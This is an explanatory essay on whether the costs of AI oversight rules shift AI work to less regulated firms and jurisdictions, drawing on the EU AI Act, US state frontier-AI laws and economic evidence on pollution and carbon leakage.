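# Whether oversight costs push AI deployment toward less scrutinized systems and jurisdictions

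## How an oversight rule can move work

Governments increasingly require companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence to document, test and report on their systems and monitor them in use. Meeting such a rule takes staff, computing power and time, and a company may also have to disclose things it would rather keep private or face lawsuits over them. Together, these burdens are the rule's oversight cost. No government can impose that cost on every AI system in the world. Some countries have few rules, many rules exempt small companies or certain kinds of system, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for download. So a new rule raises the oversight cost of some AI work relative to other work that could replace it.

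People disagree about whether oversight costs move work elsewhere or push firms to find better methods. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers take their work to the countries that supervise AI least. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports and criticises this warning, treating it as part of a wider belief that countries must give up protective measures to stay competitive. Economists call the opposite view, that regulatory costs lead firms to better methods, the Porter hypothesis. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) predicts something similar for AI. It argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance, because doing it by hand is expensive and selling worldwide means satisfying several regulators at once. Both effects can occur together, since a developer can automate its documentation and still train its next model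 abroad. The disagreement is about how large each effect is, which general arguments do little to settle.

### What a rule costs, and what firms do about it

Some oversight costs are fixed. A company has to read the law, hire someone who understands it and set up record-keeping, which costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Other costs recur with each system or user. If a rule requires people to review flagged conversations, for example, the cost grows with the number of conversations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which concerns the European Union's AI Act, similarly distinguishes the work of understanding the law from the development work of building compliance into a particular system.

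When a rule delays a finished product, the firm loses what the product would have earned in the meantime, so delay usually hurts firms with large sales more (a start-up about to run out of cash is an exception). The cost of disclosure is the hardest to estimate. A test result or incident report can help a competitor, a plaintiff or an attacker. Disclosure hurts a firm most when the results are bad, so the firms with the strongest reason to avoid a disclosure rule may well be those whose systems most need scrutiny.

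A firm facing these costs has several responses open to it:

- Comply, and absorb the cost or pass it on in prices.
- Move the work, by training or hosting a model in another country or giving the job to an affiliate there.
- Withdraw the product from the regulated market, or keep selling it with some features cut.
- Reclassify, which means redesigning or restructuring the system so that the rule no longer applies to it.
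- Innovate, and find a cheaper way to comply.

Customers can respond too, by switching to a different system.

Writers on AI don't always distinguish moving work from withdrawing it. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations never build or later abandon AI systems, uses "regulatory flight" for choosing not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules, which could describe either. The region's residents may still be using the product after a move, but they lose it, at least officially, after a withdrawal. Firms have different reasons to reclassify. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high compliance costs give firms a reason to escape as many of the AI Act's requirements as they can, while penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue give them a reason to respect its letter. The result is "avoision", conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance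 and unlawful evasion.

Work can also move between companies that stay where they are and obey the rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to split the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them. If only the specialist faces a minimum, and it is fairly low, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. In a numerical example with three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 on the specialists alone left two of the three products less safe than with no rule. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer made the products safer than with no rule, without reducing performance. In this model, then, regulation can make products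 safer or less safe, depending on whom it covers. The model is purely theoretical, reduces safety to a single number, and does not estimate how large the shift would be in a real market.

### When moving pays

Whether a firm can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. A location-based rule, such as a testing duty on every AI laboratory inside a country, applies because of where the firm does the work. A market-based rule applies because of where the firm sells the product or where people use it, regardless of where the firm made it.

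Suppose a firm earns a yearly profit P in the regulated market before any oversight cost, and complying would cost it C a year. Moving the work would cost M a year, with one-off expenses spread over the years in which the firm expects to benefit. Profits in other markets are the same in every case, so they can be ignored. The firm earns P − C from the regulated market if it complies and nothing if it stops selling there. If it moves the work, it earns P − M under a location-based rule, but P − M − C under a market-based rule, because it still sells to the same customers and must still comply. Under a market-based rule, moving is therefore worse than staying and complying, unless the firm has some other reason to move.

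An oversight rule imposes a fixed cost of 300,000 euros a year on each of two hypothetical firms. The small firm has revenue of 2 million euros in the regulated market, and the large firm has 2 billion. Before the rule, each keeps 10% of revenue as profit. Moving would cost the small firm 150,000 euros a year and the large firm 20 million.

| Yearly profit in the regulated market (euros) | Small firm | Large firm |
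|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Comply | −100,000 | 199.7 million |
| Move, location-based rule | 50,000 | 180 million |
| Move, market-based rule | −250,000 | 179.7 million |
| Give up the market | 0 | 0 |

The small firm relocates under a location-based rule and leaves the market under a market-based one, while the large firm complies with both. The fixed cost is 15% of the small firm's revenue and 0.015% of the large firm's. Each firm would do better to quit if its profit margin before this cost were below that percentage.

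Large firms can leave too, because the decision to move depends on whether M is smaller than C, and a firm's size matters only through those two numbers. Suppose the rule also costs each firm two months of sales. The small firm loses about 33,000 euros in profit, and the large one about 33 million, which is more than the 20 million it would pay to move. Under a location-based rule, the large firm now moves as well. M may also be much lower than 20 million for a company that already has offices and data centres in several countries. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026) models climate policy for such firms, with regional authorities setting their rules knowing that a firm can shift activity between places where it already operates.

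In electricity, the effect of a rule can depend heavily on what triggers it. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a cap on greenhouse gases from California's power supply. When the cap exempted out-of-state plants, total emissions fell by about 3%, and extra emissions from the exempt plants cancelled 62 to 65% of the regulated plants' cuts. When the cap also covered out-of-state plants, total emissions fell by 9 to 10%.

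*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British levy on the value that a foreign AI company earns in Britain. The company can't escape the levy by running its model in Oregon instead of London, but it can reduce what it owes by booking some of its profit in a low-tax country. Testing and documentation duties attach to the product itself, so companies have less room to avoid them through accounting.

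### The leakage rate

Leakage occurs when activity that a rule covers moves to where the rule does not apply. The leakage rate, L, is the rise in activity outside the rule divided by the fall inside it. If a rule leads firms to drop 100 AI deployments and 30 new ones appear outside its scope, L is 0.3. Leakage can also happen within a country. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models an emissions cap that binds a country's firms but not its households, and some of the emissions shift from the firms to the households. In AI, deployments might similarly shift to smaller companies that are exempt, or to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

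An oversight rule can reduce total activity and still increase total risk if the activity that moves outside the rule is more dangerous. Suppose a rule removes A units of activity, each carrying one unit of risk, and a fraction L of that activity reappears outside the rule at k times the risk per unit. The net reduction in risk is A(1 − kL), so the rule increases risk when kL exceeds 1. For example, if the rule removes 100 deployments, L is 0.3 and leaked deployments are twice as risky, risk falls by 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 units. If leaked deployments are instead four times as risky, the reduction is 100 × (1 − 1.2) = −20, so risk rises by 20 units.

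In the simplest version of Fowlie's model, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and only one pays for its pollution. The exempt firm replaces half of the output that the regulated firm cuts, so L is 0.5, and total pollution rises if the exempt firm pollutes more than twice as much per unit. With one regulated firm and nine exempt ones, L is 0.9, and total pollution rises if the exempt firms are more than about 11% dirtier per unit. More competition means more leakage in this model, but the model assumes that every firm sells an identical product, which AI companies do not.

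Carbon researchers usually state the rate in emissions, so their figure corresponds to kL. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), surveyed models that estimated rates from about 5% to 130%, and noted that real-world conditions made the highest ones unlikely. *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2020) splits the rate into how much foreign output responds and how dirty that output is. Its median estimate for a carbon price on US manufacturing is 46%. Fowlie and Reguant did not trust the available data on foreign emissions, so they used domestic figures, which in effect sets k to 1.

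Nobody has a comparable number for AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that rules aimed at particular uses or features push risk from visible to opaque actors, sometimes with greater intensity, and so in effect that k is above 1, but it offers no measurements. The disclosure cost described earlier is a reason to take the argument seriously, since firms with bad results have the most to gain by leaving. But a firm that moves its servers may keep its old testing habits, in which case k is close to 1.

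The expression A(1 − kL) also leaves out the main purpose of an oversight rule, which is to reduce the risk of the activity that stays. Suppose that 1,000 deployments existed before the rule, 100 left, and compliance made the remaining 900 each 10% less risky. The gain of 90 units outweighs the 20 units lost in the bad case above. The rule can also reduce risk among firms outside it if a cheaper testing method invented under the rule spreads to them. Carbon researchers count the equivalent effect as negative leakage.

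### Finding out what a rule caused

L depends on what firms would have done without the rule, which nobody observes. Researchers estimate it in three main ways.

A difference-in-differences study compares how an outcome changes in places with a rule and in places without it over the same period. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes its key assumption, parallel trends, as the claim that both groups would on average have changed by the same amount without the rule. A study of New Jersey's minimum wage, for example, used fast-food restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. Economists have worried that the standard regression can get even the sign of the effect wrong when places adopt a rule at different dates. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, re-ran 1,430 such regressions from 116 economics papers and compared the results with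 those from newer methods. The sign flipped in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons, but the sign flipped and the two estimates differed significantly in only 2.8 to 3.9%.

Leakage is the more serious problem here. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that difference-in-differences estimates are biased when a policy also affects the comparison group. For example, if activity under the rule falls from 100 to 90 and half of the lost activity moves to the comparison country, activity there rises from 100 to 105. The estimated fall would be 15, although the true fall is 10 under the rule and 5 overall. Butts's remedy is to identify the places near enough to be affected by the spillover and estimate their change separately. That works when spillovers are local, but it is much less clear what "near" means for work that can move to any country with a data centre.

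An event study tracks an outcome period by period around the date of a rule. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, notes that the estimates for the periods before the event serve as a placebo test, because an "effect" that appears before the rule exists suggests another cause. Finance researchers use the same name for a different method. According to the guide to the statistics package causalverse, they compare a company's share returns around an announcement with the returns they would normally expect, and treat the difference as the announcement's effect on the firm's value. This measures what investors expect a rule to cost the firm, including any cost they expect it to avoid.

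A synthetic control suits a rule that covers a single large place. The researcher builds a weighted average of places without the rule, with weights chosen so that it resembles the regulated place in the years before the rule, and treats any later gap between the two as the rule's effect. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2020) describes a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, used to estimate how reunification affected West German incomes. The method cannot detect an effect smaller than the outcome's usual fluctuations. It also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison places. For an EU rule on AI, the countries that would make the best comparison, such as Britain and the United States, are also where the work would most plausibly go. Leaving them out avoids this problem but makes the match poorer.

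## What AI oversight rules require and cost

The broadest AI oversight law in force in December 2026 is the European Union's AI Act. It covers any provider in the world whose models or systems reach people in the EU (Nagrath, 2026, *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*), so a laboratory can't escape it by training in Texas. Binding American rules on the largest models come from individual states. They use a different mix of triggers and apply only to the few companies that train such models.

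### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendments

Part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. A provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data, follow EU copyright law and give those other companies the information they need. The Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in this category, and must assess and reduce its risks. Nagrath reports that twelve developers have probably trained one, seven of them American and one European.

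These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when its technical discussions with a company fail. Most of the companies concerned have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties.

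The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for use in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider must manage its risks, run a quality-management system, check for bias and monitor the system after sale. Before the first sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

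None of this applies yet. The duties for listed uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 and delayed the duties for safety components by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise its cost further. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so it doesn't have to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

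The amendments also lower some costs directly. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality-management system, which the Act had previously offered only to the very smallest. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and one unit sold before the date covers later units of the same model. (This gives suppliers a reason to sell early, one of several ways to stay outside the rules that a later section takes up.)

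Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. That seems fair for a large supplier, which will face nearly the same requirements sixteen months later, but the simplified system gives a small company a real saving, as the arithmetic below shows.

### American state laws and the federal proposals

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). That threshold is ten times the EU's. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days.

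A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million a year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. It must summarise its risk assessments at each release. It must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though a smaller developer that skips its reports still breaks the law.

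SB 53 is hard to classify as location-based or market-based because it doesn't mention territory. As written, neither moving a training run to Nevada nor turning away Californian customers changes a developer's obligations. A company with no staff, servers or users in California could still argue in court that the state has no authority over it. Keeping a model in-house doesn't avoid the law either, because developers must report on internal use whether or not they release the model.

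The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, even in part. To escape it, a developer would have to move its work out of the state and stop serving people there. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Its thresholds and most of its duties match California's, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also pay for the office that supervises them.

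Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028 it will require large developers to publish frameworks and to pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm, which neither California nor New York requires. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

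Congress hasn't passed an equivalent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. That same week, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development, but not on use and deployment, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have fined large developers up to $1 million a day.

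The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that it overrides less state law, requires outside audits and would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. The House sent it to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

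| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Offering a model in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Market-based |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Begins December 2027 and August 2028 | Supplying a system for a listed use, or as a safety component, in the EU | Market-based |
| California SB 53 | In force | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | No territorial limit stated |
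| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Same thresholds, plus development, deployment or operation in New York | Both |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developing or deploying frontier AI in interstate or foreign commerce | Both |

So frontier companies cannot avoid any current rule just by moving their work and keeping their customers. The June federal draft would not have changed this, since the state laws it spared were those on use and deployment, which apply where the customers are.

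### What compliance costs

Most of these duties impose fixed costs, because a developer writes one framework, and one report per release, however many users it has. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are partly an exception, because they include monitoring each system after sale.

How much a rule adds to a firm's costs also depends on what the firm was already doing. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported enough. The law also accepts a system card, which many developers already publish to describe a new model's tests and limits, in place of a separate report. For a company that already publishes these documents, the cost of SB 53 is the extra work of meeting fixed deadlines, reporting on internal use and having lawyers check every statement. Counting the company's whole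 safety budget as the cost of the law would exaggerate the burden many times over.

The EU's legislators cited costs when they postponed the high-risk duties, and Nagrath, writing for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that those costs will weaken American firms against Chinese ones. Neither gives a figure, but assumed staffing levels can show how the burden varies with a firm's size.

Suppose that a European supplier needs two specialists for firm-wide work, mainly quality management and following the law, and one more for each high-risk system it sells. Each specialist costs €100,000 a year, and each system brings in €2 million. With n systems, the cost as a share of revenue is

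(200,000 + 100,000 × n) / (2,000,000 × n).

For a single system, this is 300,000 / 2,000,000, or 15%, the same as for the small firm in the earlier example. For five systems, it is 700,000 / 10,000,000, or 7%. If the simplified quality-management system halves the firm-wide cost, the single-system figure falls to 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10%.

A large frontier developer that starts with no compliance staff, hires 40 people at $500,000 each, and spends $5 million on audits and its share of the regulators' expenses would spend 40 × $0.5 million + $5 million = $25 million a year. The state laws define a large developer as one with at least $500 million in revenue, so this cost is at most 5% of its revenue. A developer that already does most of the compliance work might hire only ten people, for a total of $10 million a year.

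| Firm | Assumed yearly cost | Yearly revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of one high-risk system | €300,000 | €2 million | 15% |
| The same supplier, simplified quality management | €200,000 | €2 million | 10% |
| Supplier of five high-risk systems | €700,000 | €10 million | 7% |
| Frontier developer just over the threshold, starting from nothing | $25 million | $500 million | 5% |
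| The same developer, already publishing its safety work | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| AI business with $13 billion in revenue, starting from nothing | $25 million | $13 billion | 0.2% |

The last row uses the yearly AI revenue that Microsoft projected in early 2025, as Nagrath reports it, and a leading laboratory may well earn more in 2026. The pattern would hold even if the staffing numbers were wrong by a factor of three. Tripling the cost in the last row raises it to about 0.6% of revenue, still far below the one-product supplier's share. To keep its cost to 1% of revenue, that supplier could spend only €20,000 a year on compliance, a fifth of one specialist's salary.

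The postponement saves the small supplier money too. Sixteen months at €300,000 a year is €400,000, or 20% of a year's revenue, although a company that has already hired its specialists won't save the full amount.

Legal exposure is also part of the cost of oversight, and penalties vary widely. If a developer with $500 million in revenue ignored both state laws for a year in which it released three models, it would commit eight violations by failing to publish a framework and three release reports and withholding four quarterly summaries. California could fine it up to $8 million. New York could fine it up to $22 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other seven. Each maximum is below the $25 million that compliance costs a developer starting from nothing, but the combined $30 million exceeds it, and one compliance team can serve both states. The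 federal draft's penalty of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, or 73% of the developer's revenue.

In the EU, the flat maximum fine of €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for companies with turnover below €500 million, so a model provider with €50 million in turnover could in principle owe 30% of it. For larger companies, the maximum is 3% of turnover. Nagrath objects that this percentage counts revenue from unrelated businesses. For Microsoft, 3% of its $281.7 billion in revenue for fiscal 2025 is about $8.5 billion, or 65% of its projected AI revenue. That is a maximum and not an expected cost, but it gives a diversified company a reason to comply carefully or to keep a minor AI product out of Europe.

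Nagrath's complaint about China is a less persuasive argument about leakage. Chinese developers bear less of the burden because their chatbots have about 0.03% of the European market. But a Chinese company that won European customers would take on the same duties, and an American laboratory that moved to China and kept its European customers would save nothing. The advantage she describes comes from selling less in Europe, which few American firms would choose for its own sake.

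### Delay

Delays can cost a company selling a frontier model more than paperwork does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI set these standards itself, and no law required it to hold the model back.

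A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the gap was between two and seven weeks. The cost to OpenAI depends on how much a new model adds to sales, since the old one stays on the market. If a hypothetical developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and a new model adds 10%, or $1 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $38 million in sales ($1,000 million × 2/52), and a seven-week delay costs about $135 million. Profit would fall by less, because some customers only postpone their spending and the company saves the cost of serving them, but it could fall by more if customers switch to a competitor's model and stay there. Either way, a delay of a few weeks can cost about as much as a year of the documentation assumed above.

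Current law forces little of this kind of delay on frontier developers. California and New York require the release report by the time of release, so a company with its documents ready doesn't have to wait, and neither law gives the state a veto. New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement first, but the filing involves no testing. The EU can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only case by case. Its conformity assessment for high-risk systems must be completed before a product's first sale, but the EU has just postponed that requirement.

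SB 53 can still make a voluntary delay binding. If a large developer's framework commits it to holding back models that fail a given test, releasing one anyway is a violation. The penalty of up to $1 million is far less than the $38 million in the example, so it would hardly deter a company determined to release. A developer can also avoid a violation by promising less in its framework. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would constrain a developer much more, because the government would decide when deployment could resume and the developer couldn't plan around the date.

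## Moving production abroad after pollution and carbon rules

Economists have debated for decades whether environmental rules drive factories abroad, and they have far more data on this than anyone has on AI. Most of these rules are location-based. A Mexican smelter can sell lead to American buyers without meeting American air-quality standards, so a producer can avoid the cost of those standards by moving production to Mexico. The evidence is therefore more relevant to location-based AI rules than to market-based laws such as the EU AI Act.

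The pollution haven effect is the claim that stricter rules shift some polluting production or trade to places with laxer rules. It is often confused with the pollution haven hypothesis, the stronger claim that differences in rules determine where polluting industries locate.

American trade with Mexico and Canada shows that the pollution haven effect can exist when the pollution haven hypothesis is false, because rules can shift some trade while resources and wages explain most of the pattern. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied about 130 manufacturing sectors between 1977 and 1986. The United States bought its pollution-intensive goods mainly from Canada, a rich country with presumably strict rules, and cleaner goods from Mexico, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Levinson and Taylor think the likely reason is Canada's natural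 resources and Mexico's cheap labour. But the sectors whose pollution-control costs rose most over the decade also saw the largest rise in net imports from both countries. In this simple comparison, the result is statistically significant only for Canada.

### American air-quality rules

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for four air pollutants. Each year it checks every county against each limit. A factory in a county over the limit for a pollutant it emits faces much stricter controls than an identical factory in a cleaner county, so researchers can compare the two.

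*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) matched these county ratings to 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987. It compared polluting plants in counties over a limit with polluting plants elsewhere, and with clean plants in the same county so that a local recession would not be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Between 1972 and 1987, counties over a limit lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties, equal to 3.4% of all manufacturing jobs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs.

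The estimate also doesn't show how many jobs left the country. It counts a job that moves from a regulated county to a cleaner one twice, which is the spillover problem described earlier. If every lost job had moved this way, the true loss in the regulated counties would be half the estimate and the national loss would be zero. Greenstone doubts that this explains everything, because counties go over the pollution limits and come back under them, so moving to a cleaner county may not avoid regulation for long. Steel and paper mills are also expensive to rebuild.

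*U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006) examined how much production moved abroad, using the same county ratings and data on 2,235 American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. On average, 6% of a firm's American plants in a given industry fell under the stricter controls. Hanna estimated that having this average share of regulated plants, rather than none, raised a firm's foreign assets in that industry by 5.3% and its foreign output by 9%. The extra foreign assets totaled about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

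The firms mostly expanded factories they already owned. Regulation had no detectable effect on whether a firm started investing abroad or on how many countries it operated in, and larger firms accounted for most of the increase. The share of investment going to poorer countries didn't change either, which is evidence against the pollution haven hypothesis. Hanna treats the estimates as a lower bound on the effect of a uniform national rule, because a firm facing strict controls in one county could also move to another county.

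Levinson and Taylor corrected a bias in earlier work and found a larger effect on trade. Most researchers had measured how strict a rule was by a sector's spending on pollution control. But when the dirtiest parts of a sector move abroad, average spending in the remaining parts falls. Imports then rise while the rule appears to get cheaper, which hides the effect. Levinson and Taylor instead predicted each sector's costs from the incomes and pollution levels of the states where it operated.

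| Average manufacturing sector, 1977–86 | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly net imports due to pollution-control costs, uncorrected | $6 million | $53 million |
| The same, corrected | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in two-way trade | $154 million | $601 million |
| Corrected rise as a share of that growth | 9% | 13% |

The predictors fail a standard validity test, so the corrected figures deserve some caution. But the corrected figures stayed above the uncorrected ones whenever Levinson and Taylor changed the set of predictors.

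### Carbon prices and treaties

Relocation can undermine carbon rules more than local pollution rules, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. In the simulations the IPCC surveyed, estimates of leakage, the share of emissions cuts offset by increases abroad, ranged from about 5% to 130%.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, studied how trade changed after the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries but not developing ones. They calculated the carbon embodied in imports, meaning all the carbon emitted in making the goods and their inputs, for 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. A country with a target imported about 8% more embodied carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have. The evidence for this increase was robust in at least five of the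 industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood.

The 8% is the percentage rise in carbon imported from countries without targets, whereas a leakage rate is the amount of that rise divided by the cut in domestic emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon and imports another 20 in goods made in countries without targets. If Kyoto cuts the country's own emissions by 7 units and raises its carbon imports by 8%, or 1.6 units, the leakage rate is 1.6 / 7, or 23%. If the country had imported 60 units to begin with, the rate would be 4.8 / 7, or 69%.

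The 7% cut comes from a companion study by Aichele and Felbermayr, which also found that Kyoto did not lower countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything their residents consume. If that is right, imports offset the whole cut. A later study, *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, put leakage at slightly above 4% of traded carbon dioxide. It also showed that the earlier trade estimates depend strongly on Eastern European countries, whose industries were changing for many other reasons.

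Studies of the EU's Emissions Trading System have mostly found no leakage. The system, which began in 2005, caps emissions from power plants and factories and requires a tradable permit for each tonne. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared four measures of the system's strictness with trade flows and found no evidence of leakage. In an early version of this work, the carbon cost ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, so a strong link to imports should have shown up.

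Multinationals can move production most easily, but *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause them to shift emissions between countries. A study of French manufacturers, summarised by the asset manager Mirova, compared regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16% without significantly raising imports or detectably reducing output or jobs.

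Aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann (2019) found that the EU's emissions trading system raised regulated manufacturers' fixed assets by 12.1% on average, which does not suggest that many were leaving Europe. But the rise was only 2.1% for a subgroup of multinationals with especially low relocation costs. Those firms may have put some of their new investment elsewhere while keeping their European plants.

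The forecasts and the measurements differ partly because many simulations include leakage through energy prices, which studies of trade flows don't measure. When regulated countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule that reduced demand for chips in one country and so made them cheaper for developers elsewhere.

The European carbon rule also cost most firms little in its first decade, because permits were plentiful, prices were low, and factories received many permits free. A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year would pay €2 million a year to buy all its permits at €20 a tonne. If it gets 80% of them free but would lose those by closing, moving abroad saves only €400,000 a year, which may not pay for a new factory.

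Prices have risen sharply since 2018, and the EU gives away fewer permits. If the same plant had to buy half its permits at €80 each, moving would save it €4 million a year, ten times as much. The French data end in 2012 and the other three papers had appeared by 2019, so their results say little about what firms do at today's prices. (The EU has also added a charge on the carbon in some imports, which a later section covers.)

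California's carbon market gives the strongest evidence of firms moving emissions. It began in 2013 and covers industrial plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) tracked 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed American companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising outside money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states, and raised emissions at their plants elsewhere by 29% relative to companies with no Californian plants. Companies that could raise money easily made neither change.

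Bartram and colleagues argue that a company short of cash has to choose which plants to run at high output. The carbon price makes a Californian plant less attractive than a similar one in Texas, even if both are profitable. The companies shifted output mainly to plants that did the same job and had spare capacity, often in nearby or less regulated states. The extra cost to these firms was equivalent to a 9% rise in their tax bill.

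Total emissions at the constrained companies rose by as much as 21%. The direction of the shift is easier to believe than its size, because the increase looks too large for relocation alone. If a company had 100 units of emissions, 13 of them in California, a 33% cut there would remove 4.3 units and a 29% rise elsewhere would add 25.2, for a net increase of about 21. That is almost six units added elsewhere for every unit cut in California, which relocation could cause only if the other plants emitted about six times as much for the same output. More likely, some of the increase had other causes, such as weaker companies recovering from the financial crisis.

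### Lead batteries in Mexico

Trade figures don't show what happens in the places where production moves. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies that found stricter American rules raised net imports, but none of the four examined foreign production or pollution. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen traced the effects of a rule on one industry through to the harm abroad.

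Recyclers melt down nearly all used lead-acid batteries to recover the lead, and the process can pollute the air nearby. In January 2009 the EPA cut the permitted level of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The United States had hazardous waste export agreements only with Canada and Mexico, so Mexico was in practice the only poorer country that could take the batteries. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new standard at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or about $690,000 each.

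Lead in the air near the affected American sites, most of them battery recyclers, fell 44% relative to sites that already met the standard. Some of this drop came from recycling less. American output of recycled lead fell 13% between 2007 and 2014, and only 10 of the 15 plants that operated in 2007 were still running at the end of 2014. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. A statistical test places the break in the trend between May and August 2009, a few months after the rule took effect. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the previous five years, while similar Mexican industries shrank by about 2%.

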